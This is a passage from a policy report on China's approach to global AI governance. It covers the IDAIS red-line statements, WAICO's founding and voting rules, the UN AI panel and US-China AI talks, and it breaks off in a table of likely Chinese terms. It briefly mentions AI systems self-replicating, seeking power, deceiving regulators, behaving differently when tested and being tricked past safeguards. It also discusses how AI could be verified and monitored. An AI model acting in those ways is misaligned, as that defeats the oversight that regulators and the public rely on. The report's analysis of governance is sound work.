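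A safety rule that set a common ceiling on training would let Chinese companies catch up, because American companies would have to stop at the ceiling. But a rule that let companies exceed it if they were approved on the basis of American tests would preserve the American lead, as Dong fears.

CoinGeek, a trade website, reports that the China Association for Science and Technology and several other Chinese groups shunned the 2026 NeurIPS conference, one of the most important in AI, after its organisers refused papers from certain Chinese scholars and barred them from reviewing because of US sanctions. The dispute closely resembled the one over Huawei and the IEEE seven years earlier. Some weeks after shunning the conference, the Chinese groups issued a joint initiative opposing "technological hegemony" and exclusive "small circles". According to Digital Watch's *China science groups release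 global AI governance initiative*, Liang Zheng of Tsinghua, who was quoted in the announcement, pointed instead to the widening gap in ability between countries and the difficulty of reaching any consensus.

### Development first, through the United Nations

Yao Xu and colleagues (2026) focus on that gap, which they call the "intelligence divide", in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, which Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance published for the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. One of their examples is the price of using a chatbot. Companies charge by the token, a fragment of text, and most leading models need fewer tokens for English than for other languages. A business in Thailand or East Africa may therefore pay for several times as many tokens as an English-speaking one to express the same thing.

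Yao Xu and colleagues argue that countries without their own models will supply raw data and then pay for services built from it. They add that rich countries wrote nearly all the main AI rules, including the EU's AI Act and the G7's code. In the Chinese version, they describe a crisis of legitimacy in which the majority must bear rules made by a few. They propose building up local computing, skilled staff and models for languages with little training data, because supplying only equipment and short training courses would create a new dependence.

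They want the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, and in the Chinese version they suggest that China push for a "more representative" coordinating body there. But they admit that the UN lacks resources and efficiency and struggles to bring the great powers together, and they conclude that it is better suited to coordinating others and building their capacity. A body with that role would be much closer to an AI cooperation body than to a global AI authority.

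The Fudan team does not expect a single, demanding set of global rules soon. It advises governments to look for the "maximum common denominator" and start with restraints that benefit everyone, on disinformation, cyberattacks and the misuse of models. It also recommends "interface-based cooperation", meaning agreement on data formats, testing tools and connections between systems. Engineers could continue this work even when their governments are on bad terms.

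The team puts development first, but it also wants firm red lines against the loss of control over highly autonomous systems, mistakes by autonomous weapons, and AI attacks on power grids, financial systems and satellites. It asks for binding UN rules on autonomous weapons, and blames the lack of progress partly on the need for consensus. Governments have discussed these weapons under a UN convention since 2014, and a few objections can stop the talks. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 favours consensus for AI as a whole, so an agency on that model could stall in the same way.

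Yao Xu and colleagues argue that binding limits face another obstacle because experts disagree about what would count as artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across most fields. Governments might therefore miss its arrival and act too late, or mistakenly think it had arrived and restrict harmless research. The team proposes no test to settle the question and does not say who would decide that a developer had crossed a red line.

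Governments elsewhere also emphasise development. Organisers of the UN's Geneva dialogue in July 2026 received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Brookings reports that only governments ranked capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. A body in which only governments vote would therefore probably lean towards the Fudan team's priorities, whatever China did.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

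The best-known Chinese support for verified limits comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Two of its four founders are Chinese: Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu. The others are Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Each meeting ended with a joint statement.

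| Meeting | Red lines | Checks on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Not yet defined, but crossing one would mean shutting down the system and all its copies | Compulsory registration of powerful models, government monitoring of large data centres, independent audits |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks causing serious harm, or deceiving regulators about these abilities | Registration of large training runs, and an international audit of each country's rules |
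| Venice, September 2024 | The Beijing list, with early-warning thresholds set below it | An international body of national safety authorities, audited safety cases, and research into ways for states to check one another |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for things AI must never do | An international body to coordinate standards and verification |
| London, 2026 | Focus on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Stronger capacity to evaluate models |

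The Oxford statement, which appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), would be hard to reconcile with China's policy of sharing open models. Its signatories wanted developers to register their models, including open-source copies and modified versions, and to be able to shut down every copy of a system that crossed a red line, which is impossible once other people have downloaded it. Liu and the Fudan team both want open Chinese models to spread, though for different reasons, so a strict shut-down rule would divide them from the scientists more than any question about the UN would.

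IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Beijing meeting, proposed making each country's access to global markets depend on whether international auditors found its regulations strong enough. Beijing condemns such pressure when Washington applies it alone, but these auditors would answer to more than one government. Some Chinese signatories had a commercial stake in the outcome. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists the chief executive of Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, two companies that build leading Chinese models.

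The Venice meeting produced the most detailed plan. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) would require a developer whose model passed an early-warning threshold to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that the design is safe. National authorities would enforce this at first. Later, states might check one another's declarations of large training runs through outside auditors, software records and mechanisms built into chips. The signatories wanted researchers from many countries to develop these methods and test them by trying to defeat them.

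On 31 July 2025, six days after the Shanghai meeting ended, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking functions in its H20 chip. The scientists had asked for jointly tested devices, while the regulator was objecting to functions that an American company might build to suit American law, so the two positions are compatible. But the summons suggests that scientists' support for verification in principle would not be enough to get a particular device into a Chinese data centre.

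The London statement of 2026 had a narrower aim. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises its warning that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. The signatories urged governments to protect critical infrastructure and strengthen the safeguards on advanced models. The Chinese and US governments would want to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI for such attacks, and could do much of that work without admitting inspectors.

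Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed the first three statements, is the most pessimistic about the longer term. He said on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk (quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026). Zeng also briefed the UN Security Council at its July 2023 debate and proposed that it consider a working group on AI for peace and security. China would be well protected under such an arrangement because it has a veto in the Council.

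Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua who studies public policy, signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. On the same panel as Zeng, he said the many regional and bilateral AI agreements were fragmented and less effective than they should be. He may have been arguing for a stronger central body or for better coordination among existing bodies.

### Whether AI can be inspected like nuclear material

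Chinese scholars have written more about verification than about the IAEA. Dong's article and the first three IDAIS statements do not mention the agency. The Fudan team's chapter on the future of governance suggests building on the ITU and the UN's committee on outer space, neither of which has inspectors. These scholars' arguments are still relevant to the main objections to an "IAEA for AI".

Dong comes closest to testing the comparison. Dong argues that governments could agree to arms control during the Cold War without first trusting one another because they could check on each other with seismic sensors, satellites and inspections. This reverses a common Chinese and American recommendation to rebuild trust before cooperating. For AI, developers could keep tamper-evident records of which model they ran, what tools it used and what it did. Mathematicians could sometimes prove that code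 written by a model does what it should. A company could use cryptography to prove facts about a model to an outsider without revealing its weights or data.

But Dong thinks past arms control inspections offer only limited guidance. AI models are opaque, developers update them quickly, and a model, unlike uranium, may behave differently when it recognises a test. Dong therefore rejects one-off certificates and wants continuous, independent checks that rivals design together. Some of the proposed tools, including the cryptographic proofs, are less mature than the article implies. Dong concedes that the benchmarks and rules are far from settled, but leaves open who would employ the inspectors and what would happen to a state that failed an inspection.

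A second objection to the IAEA model is that great powers could control it. Dong writes that Beijing cannot separate tests based on closed American models from the interests of the companies that own them, and that a promise no outsider can check does little to reassure Washington. Joint design would partly address both concerns, but it would not remove the advantage of countries with the most computing power. According to the Chinese version of the Fudan report, those countries are better placed to shape the rules and their enforcement when governance relies on compute. By that reasoning, an agency that regulated training runs by size, as in the Berkeley draft treaty, would give the most influence to the United States, followed by China.

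The IAEA also inspects the five recognised nuclear powers much less than its other members. The Venice plan has no exempt class and would apply to developers according to what their models can do, so the United States and China would face the heaviest inspections, the reverse of the nuclear arrangement. Neither country has accepted comparable inspection of its most advanced military technology. The Fudan team wants both technologically powerful states and the Global South involved, but does not say whether they should have equal votes.

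Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, lists two Chinese experts, Zeng Yi and the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, as members of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which formally discussed the idea of an agency. The body's final report, published in September 2024, recommended a scientific panel, a global dialogue and a fund for capacity building. It did not recommend an agency at that stage, but accepted that states might need one with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks grew. Because the report was collective, it shows only what Zeng and Zhang could accept.

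### How far the scholars predict policy

Several of these people have close ties to the Chinese state. Fu Ying, who signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, is a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. She, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan are also leading figures in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together existing research institutions. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the association mainly represents China in international discussions of AI, including those with other countries' AI safety institutes. It also advises the government, but does not appear to be set up to test advanced models independently. It gives Beijing a way to explore proposals outside the UN without committing to them.

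Access to officials has not always changed what China did. IDAIS, which organised the scientists' meeting in Beijing in March 2024, reported that senior officials were enthusiastic about the red lines presented there. Two months later, China did not sign the Seoul ministers' statement on severe AI risks. Officials may have liked the idea of red lines but objected to the Seoul forum.

Similar wording is also weak evidence of influence, because China's ambassador had already asked for a "stop button" at the UN in July 2023, three months before the first dialogue. MIRI, the Berkeley institute whose researchers drafted the AI treaty, has collected official Chinese statements about keeping AI under control. MIRI wants an international agreement to halt superintelligence, so its collection shows which Chinese statements support that aim, but not how common they are.

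Concern about losing control of AI is nonetheless respectable in official circles. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) covers a warning about this risk from Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April. In July 2026 the People's Daily published an interview with Xue Lan on AI risks and China's responsibility for governing them, according to Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese affairs. A Party newspaper would probably not have published the interview if the leadership considered the subject off limits.

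Ministries may still have other priorities. CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI* discusses a white paper on generative AI from a research academy under China's industry ministry. The white paper's main concerns included online information and network security. Chinese drafters of a technical standard for generative AI at first mentioned long-term risks, including deception by AI and help with biological weapons, but the first draft of a more authoritative national standard left those risks out. By 2025, however, the director of the research academy's AI institute had signed the Shanghai statement.

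The Fudan report is useful evidence of what a well-connected institution can publish, but not of independent opinion about Beijing's plans. The centre's executive director, Chen Zhimin, called WAICO "a major step forward in global AI governance" in CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (2026). The Chinese version of the report prints a paragraph on American policy twice. The first version has accusations that Washington is building an alliance-based "blockade" and "de-Sinicised" technology circles, and the second changes these terms to "management" and "autonomous" circles. Someone apparently softened the paragraph and forgot to delete the original. The English version keeps the harsher wording, with "containment" and "de-Chinafication", so foreign readers cannot assume that a translation will be milder.

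The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", one of the problems that Carnegie Endowment (2024) raises about reading Chinese discussions of AI. A Chinese author who calls for AI *anquan* may mean preventing a model from escaping control, protecting a network from hackers or keeping forbidden material offline. Joint statements are less ambiguous because both sides agree on a text, but their English and Chinese versions can still differ. In the English version of the Oxford statement, developers "should" satisfy regulators that an advanced system will not cross a red line, whereas in the Chinese version they must prove it and obtain the regulators' approval.

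Counts of Chinese publications do not show how many experts hold each view. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined 61 Chinese sources that discussed four Western texts on AI risk and found that 85 per cent took no position on them. Discussions of one text, the "AI 2027" scenario, drew nearly 200,000 views on the question-and-answer site Zhihu. These figures measure public interest and the tone of coverage. The scientists at the dialogues were invited to discuss extreme risks, so their agreement cannot show what most Chinese AI researchers think.

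## The Shanghai organisation and the UN process, 2025–2026

On 25 July 2025 a group of Chinese and Western scientists ended a meeting in Shanghai by calling for verifiable red lines for AI. The next day Premier Li Qiang opened the city's annual World AI Conference. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and complained of chip shortages and limits on the exchange of researchers. He proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) that would help countries share technology and coordinate their rules, a much less demanding purpose than establishing verifiable red lines.

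China also published a Global AI Governance Action Plan that day. Its thirteen points are more practical than the principles Xi Jinping announced in 2023. They include building data centres and networks in developing countries, writing standards through the ITU, ISO and IEC, and sharing information about threats. The plan also supports two new UN bodies, a scientific panel and a regular dialogue among governments. It calls for risk assessments and for ways to trace what AI systems do, but sets no limit on training and proposes no inspectors.

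The Trump administration had released its own AI Action Plan three days earlier. In it, the administration complained that the UN, the ITU and other bodies had promoted burdensome rules, and that Chinese companies were trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It also planned to export complete packages of chips, models and software to its partners. Both governments were therefore offering their technology to other countries while accusing each other of trying to capture international institutions.

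Xi himself promoted WAICO at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in South Korea on 1 November 2025 (Fudan University, *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). President Trump had already left the country. By June 2026, the Chinese government was describing the project as a response to the Global South's call to close the "digital and intelligent divide" (CGTN, 2026).

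### The Global Governance Initiative and the white paper

WAICO belongs to the Global Governance Initiative, Xi's plan for reforming international institutions, which he announced at a summit in Tianjin on 1 September 2025. The initiative has five "core concepts": sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and "real actions". The State Council Information Office explained them at length in its June 2026 white paper on global governance. The paper reports support from "nearly 160 countries and international organizations", a figure that does not separate countries from organizations. More than 60 countries have joined the initiative's Group of Friends.

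The white paper identifies three faults in the present system: the UN's authority is under attack, its institutions are ineffective, and developing countries have too little say in them. It blames the attack on "a certain major power", clearly the United States, which has left some international bodies, stopped funding others, blocked Security Council resolutions and paralysed the World Trade Organization's dispute system.

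Most of that charge is accurate. Trump began withdrawing from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement on his first day back in office. In July 2025 his government announced that the US would leave UNESCO, and in January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from 66 more organisations, 31 of them UN bodies. The complaint about Security Council resolutions is weaker, because China uses its veto too. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions on North Korea that the other thirteen members supported.

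On representation, the white paper repeats Beijing's charge that "some countries" have delayed IMF and World Bank reform to keep their hegemony, without naming them or allowing for the mixed motives of Japan and the Europeans. It also combines two ideas of fairness, treating all states as equal whatever their size but calling for representation in finance to "better reflect the realities of the world economy".

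Beijing wants to reform the international system. According to the white paper, the system does not need to be dismantled or completely replaced, and countries should support the existing order "instead of reinventing the wheel". This position is in tension with the paper's praise for new organisations. One is the International Organization for Mediation, which settles disputes between states. Thirty-three countries signed its convention in Hong Kong in May 2025, the convention took effect that August, and the organisation began work in October. The paper also mentions WAICO and a World Data Organization in Beijing.

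China could reply that these bodies fill gaps. The white paper lists AI among the fields without adequate governance, and there was no UN agency for AI for WAICO to replace. China also has good reasons to want the UN to survive, since it has a veto in the Security Council and its share of the regular budget has risen from less than 1 per cent in 2000 to over 20 per cent in 2025. Its claim to be reforming the system is therefore plausible for the UN as a whole, but in AI, Beijing was designing a new institution before anyone had settled what the UN would do.

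The white paper contains little about the kind of power an AI institution should have. It proposes AI governance that guards a "red line of security and ethics" and gives countries equal rights, and it proposes that weapons stay under human control at all times. It does not specify who would decide that a country had crossed the red line, or what would happen next.

### Signatures and ratifications

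Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other governments signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, although WAICO is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports.

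Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (China Central Television, 2026). On 9 November a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the organisation had 38 founding members, according to the business news outlet Yicai (2026).

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 of them. Sixteen are in Asia (SESEC counts Russia as Asian), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The list includes large democracies such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa as well as close partners of Beijing such as Belarus, Cuba and Pakistan. It does not include India, Mexico, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, or any member of the G7 or the European Union.

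SESEC also cites an estimate by a Chinese government-linked centre that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's land and population. Ordinary population figures give a lower total of about 3.3 billion people, or two-fifths of humanity, and more than 40 per cent of those people live in China. The membership is large for a new organisation, and any state may apply, but it is far from the universal participation that Beijing usually means by true multilateralism.

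Signing does not by itself bind a government. The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it or accepted it in another legal form. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, in a decision published by Beijing Daily (2026). Russia followed with a government order accepting the agreement, signed by Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin and published on 18 November, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti (2026). Sputnik adds that Russia's Foreign Ministry would notify the Chinese government, so Beijing evidently keeps the official record of who has joined. In early December it was unclear whether a third country had ratified or accepted the agreement and so brought it into force.

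### What the agreement provides

When WAICO was founded, outsiders knew little about how it would work or who would pay for it. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has since described the agreement article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, building skills, encouraging open-source projects, and coordinating national strategies, rules and technical standards. It is also supposed to promote "convergence" with the UN's work on AI.

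A Council of all members makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can decide only if at least two-thirds of the members attend. It tries to reach consensus, but if "every effort" fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 of those 26 could pass a decision. If all 38 voted, a decision would need 26 votes, so China would need twelve partners to block it. Magliveras worries instead about the organisation starting work with only three members, because two of them could meet and decide for the whole body. He calculates that one vote in favour would be enough, but that would be true only if the other member abstained.

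These rules are more equal than those of any bank China has helped to found. At the AIIB, China alone has enough votes to block the most important decisions, and at the New Development Bank the founders keep a majority of the votes. WAICO gives its founders no such privilege, so the other members could in principle outvote China. The two-thirds rule also departs from Xi's 2023 initiative, which favoured consensus.

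Beijing may have found that risk easy to accept because WAICO's decisions seem unlikely to constrain it. Magliveras speculates that the organisation might one day issue legally binding principles without a new treaty, but the functions he lists are mainly coordinating, sharing and promoting, and none clearly gives it that power. He also describes no inspectors, no duty to declare data centres or training runs, and no penalties, so on this evidence WAICO is a body for cooperation on AI.

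WAICO's members will pay annual dues on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The union sorts countries into ten contribution classes, plus another for the least developed. WAICO can also consider members' level of development and ability to pay. It may earn income from projects, and it may accept gifts from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gifts do not distort its purposes.

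Donations to WAICO could matter more than members' dues. Most members have small budgets and no leading AI company, so the Chinese government, Alibaba or Huawei would be obvious donors. The Council could refuse their money, but a Togolese minister who wants a training centre has little reason to vote against the country paying for it. If China became the main donor, it could also put pressure on WAICO by withholding funds, as the United States did at UNESCO in 2011.

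A member can leave with one year's written notice but must still pay what it owes. Magliveras does not describe how members could amend the agreement, although amendment rules are central to China's complaint about the IMF. The Council has yet to work out other important details, including its rules of procedure and the exact scale of dues. According to SESEC, WAICO had also not settled its leadership.

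The table compares the known rules with what China objects to elsewhere.

| Matter | WAICO | What China objects to elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Open to all states, subject to the Council's approval | Supplier groups where a single member can keep an applicant out |
| Votes | Equal, with a two-thirds majority if consensus fails | An American veto over major changes at the IMF and World Bank |
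| Top posts | Council elects its chair with regard to geographical balance; head of the Secretariat not yet known | World Bank presidency that always goes to an American |
| Seat | Shanghai | American power over who can enter New York for UN meetings |
| Technology | Mostly Chinese among its members | Dependence on American chips and software |

WAICO addresses the complaints about votes and admission well, but it is open to the same kinds of complaint about the host country and technology, with China in the position of the United States. Chinese officials will decide who gets a visa for a Council meeting, unless an agreement with the host country protects delegates. SESEC reports that the Council may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. This does not help Taiwan, which has a central role in making AI chips, because Beijing does not regard it as a state.

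China is also the only member with companies near the frontier of AI. Equal votes at WAICO would not give the other members a say in which Chinese models need an export licence under the rules Beijing drafted in October 2026, just as Malaysia's vote at the UN gives it no say in American chip rules.

### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The UN process began with the Global Digital Compact, which world leaders adopted in September 2024. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote on the terms of the two bodies that China's Action Plan had supported, neither of which covers military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country. They are to write a yearly report on the evidence about AI's risks and benefits. The report may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue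 on AI Governance meets once a year, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

Guterres chose the 40 experts from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Ukraine and Tunisia abstained. China voted in favour, as did most American allies. Two of the experts are American and two are Chinese, which made it hard to claim that China had taken over the panel. The American delegate nevertheless called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's powers and warned that authoritarian governments might influence such bodies.

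The panel resembles the climate panel that Guterres mentioned to the Security Council in 2023, though it is much smaller. It can collect published research but cannot compel companies to show it unreleased models or governments to open data centres. It will therefore depend on what developers disclose, and the best-informed developers are American and Chinese. This is a milder form of the problem Sha Zukang saw in American intelligence during the test-ban talks.

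Governments' submissions to the first Dialogue put capacity building ahead of safety, which suits Beijing, but the meeting was designed to produce chairs' summaries of the discussion, not a treaty. Governments can use these summaries when they review the Global Digital Compact in 2027. Magliveras thinks these UN initiatives cannot produce binding rules. He describes the UN as lost in meaningless discussions and sees that as an opening for organisations like WAICO.

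His criticism is fair if the aim is regulation, but WAICO has no clearer power to regulate than the UN bodies do, and it has about a fifth as many members. It would have an advantage in practical projects, since a small organisation with a rich sponsor can open a training centre without waiting for 193 governments. It could also influence the UN from outside if its 38 countries agreed on a position in Shanghai and presented it together in New York.

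### Washington's refusal

The United States has rejected a central role for the UN in governing AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He repeated the point at a summit in New Delhi the following February. In his view, bureaucracy would slow useful technology, and each country should secure its own future by adopting good, preferably American, AI systems.

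Some of the American arguments do not depend on commercial interest. Many UN members censor the internet and watch their citizens closely, and rules that such governments write together could make both practices more respectable. International agreements also take years, while AI models change in months. But these arguments concern what an institution should do and who should control it, so they do not explain why the United States voted against a panel of scientists with no power over anyone.

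Washington has supported some international cooperation on AI. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that his government would lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using AI to verify compliance. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a bilateral dialogue on AI. Washington objects to an institution with authority over it, and has shown more interest in arrangements that it leads or makes with Beijing alone.

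Washington will not agree to any inspections, so Beijing can support the UN and call for global governance without having to decide which inspections it would accept. China was in a similar position in 1963, when it proposed complete nuclear disarmament. The American withdrawals have also strengthened the Chinese complaint. Officials in Nairobi or Jakarta can see, whether or not they trust Beijing, that China attends the UN's meetings and votes for its panel, while the United States, the other leading AI power, rejects them.

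### Standards, state control and the members' own plans

Michael Caster, who leads work on China at the free-speech group ARTICLE 19, made the main political case against WAICO in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments. He sees WAICO as a way to make China's approach to AI seem normal. Chinese policy is based on "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state controls the internet and digital technology within its borders. Caster argues that in practice this means accepting state control of information and putting authoritarian systems on the same footing as those that respect rights.

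He thinks WAICO can have this effect without replacing any other institution. An organisation can train officials, bring ministries together and coordinate research, and over time its methods come to look like international best practice. Members may then promote those methods in more influential bodies. He adds that China prefers UN processes in which governments decide to those that give companies and civil society an equal role, a preference it also showed in the disputes over internet names.

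This could matter for technical standards, among other things. SESEC notes that most WAICO members have limited technical ability, and leaves open whether the organisation will produce real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards. Because an ISO draft needs 75 per cent approval, 38 countries voting together could stop any draft on which fewer than 152 national bodies voted. Some WAICO members have no vote at ISO, and nothing obliges members to vote alike, but even a loose group of that size would be useful in ISO votes.

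Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Slovak think tank on Asia, thinks WAICO looks more like a container for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries than a body mainly for setting norms, as many observers treat it. At the launch Xi promised training and seminars, cooperation centres with other regions, and an AI system to warn of dangerous weather. Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread through equipment and models rather than documents. If she is right, the contracts that members sign with Chinese suppliers will be better evidence of WAICO's influence than its resolutions.

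Blablová also thinks WAICO could make AI safer in many countries if it persuaded developers to test models more rigorously before those countries adopt them, since some leading Chinese models are easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than comparable Western ones. The agreement, as Magliveras describes it, does not require such tests.

The economist Alicia García Herrero raises a commercial doubt in the same collection. Chinese companies win users by giving their models away, but they can't charge much for a model that anyone can download. Intense competition at home reduces profits further. WAICO members that build public services on free Chinese models rely on companies to keep paying to develop better ones, and on Beijing to keep allowing their export.

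Chinese officials deny that they are building a rival system. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* reports that they called WAICO a "useful supplement" to existing institutions and the UN the "main channel" for governing AI. Each member would develop AI according to its own circumstances. In November 2026, Guo said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, and invited more countries to join. According to *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a Chinese submission to the UN calls development a fundamental human right and objects to a few developed countries dictating global AI rules.

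The official reply is strongest on membership, because China invited every country to apply, whereas the G7 and the network of AI safety institutes chose their members. It is weaker on state control. Letting each government develop AI in its own way protects Kenya from foreign pressure, but it also protects a government that uses AI to find its critics. Caster objects to this, while Beijing considers such use a matter for the country concerned.

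Members have given more practical reasons for joining. Ethiopia's Ministry of Innovation and Technology said its membership reflected a commitment to AI, "digital transformation and international technology cooperation", according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Vesti reports that Russia presents AI as another area of cooperation with China. Neither government mentions American hegemony in its explanation.

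Guterres shares part of Beijing's complaint. In New Delhi in February 2026 he said that a "handful of countries" could not be left to decide AI's future, and he criticised the power of a few billionaires. His presence at the signing gave WAICO some standing, but it is poor evidence that he endorsed Chinese standards or China's view of state control. He was also building the UN's own panel and dialogue, and secretaries-general routinely attend ceremonies that large member states consider important.

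Several members have joined WAICO without leaving Western-led groups. Kenya was a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes, and in 2024 Kenya and Indonesia signed the Seoul statement on severe AI risks, which China did not sign. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which works with the OECD and which SESEC treats as WAICO's Western counterpart. Georgia is the clearest case. In September 2024 it was among the first to sign the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which is based on human rights and democracy, and less than two years later it signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Magliveras noted that no state had yet ratified the European treaty, so Georgia had made no binding commitment to either side.

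Other members depend on American hardware. Malaysia has required permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025, which helps Washington enforce its controls. The American chip rule of November 2026 covers Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, which all signed the WAICO agreement on its first day. These countries have good reason to accept Chinese training and free models, but they also have good reason not to support rules in Shanghai that might lead to the loss of their chip supply.

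## Beijing's likely terms for a global AI authority

China supports talks on an international institution to govern AI, but it has not published the terms on which it would let one inspect Chinese data centres. Some of its likely terms follow from stated policy, others follow from what it accepted or refused in earlier institutions, and a few are conjecture. Talks on AI between the Chinese and American governments since 2024 also give some idea of what each side wants.

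### Talks with Washington, 2024–2026

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The meeting ended without decisions or a joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). In Beijing's account, given in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the Chinese delegation backed the UN as the main channel for governing AI and protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI.

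Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Washington treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing AI risks, while Beijing saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had earlier talks on climate. A Chinese press release that August pointed to a second round (Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*), but none followed under Biden. The main result of this period was Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

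The talks restarted after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue but gave no agenda, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the aim was to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI.

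Chinese and US officials discussed AI again during trade consultations in September (Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). During his state visit to Washington that month, Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026)). The governments then agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November. Wu reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

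Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the meeting on 19 November, he announced that they had also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military operations, but reports a more general call by Xi for AI to remain under human control. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military agreement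 would work.

China and the United States have so far produced a dialogue, an incident channel and two general promises about human control. None of these gives either country a right to check what the other is doing. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, complains that Beijing has not set out a clear public agenda, which leaves Washington to propose most of the topics.

Some experts in both countries want to keep the talks narrow. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend exchanging technical practices and leaving export controls and open-source policy out of the talks. According to aisafetychina, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and prefers exchanges on safety tests and joint exercises. Engineers could learn to test models together through such talks, but the talks would postpone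 the hard questions about a global AI authority.

### The terms one by one

The table separates what Beijing has said from what its conduct suggests. "Firm" means China would probably stay out of the authority without the term, and "tradable" means it would probably concede the term in exchange for something else.

| Likely term | Basis | Firm or tradable |
|---|---|---|
| A link to the UN | Stated policy | Firm in principle, tradable in form |
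| No American veto that China lacks | Inference from past conduct | Firm |
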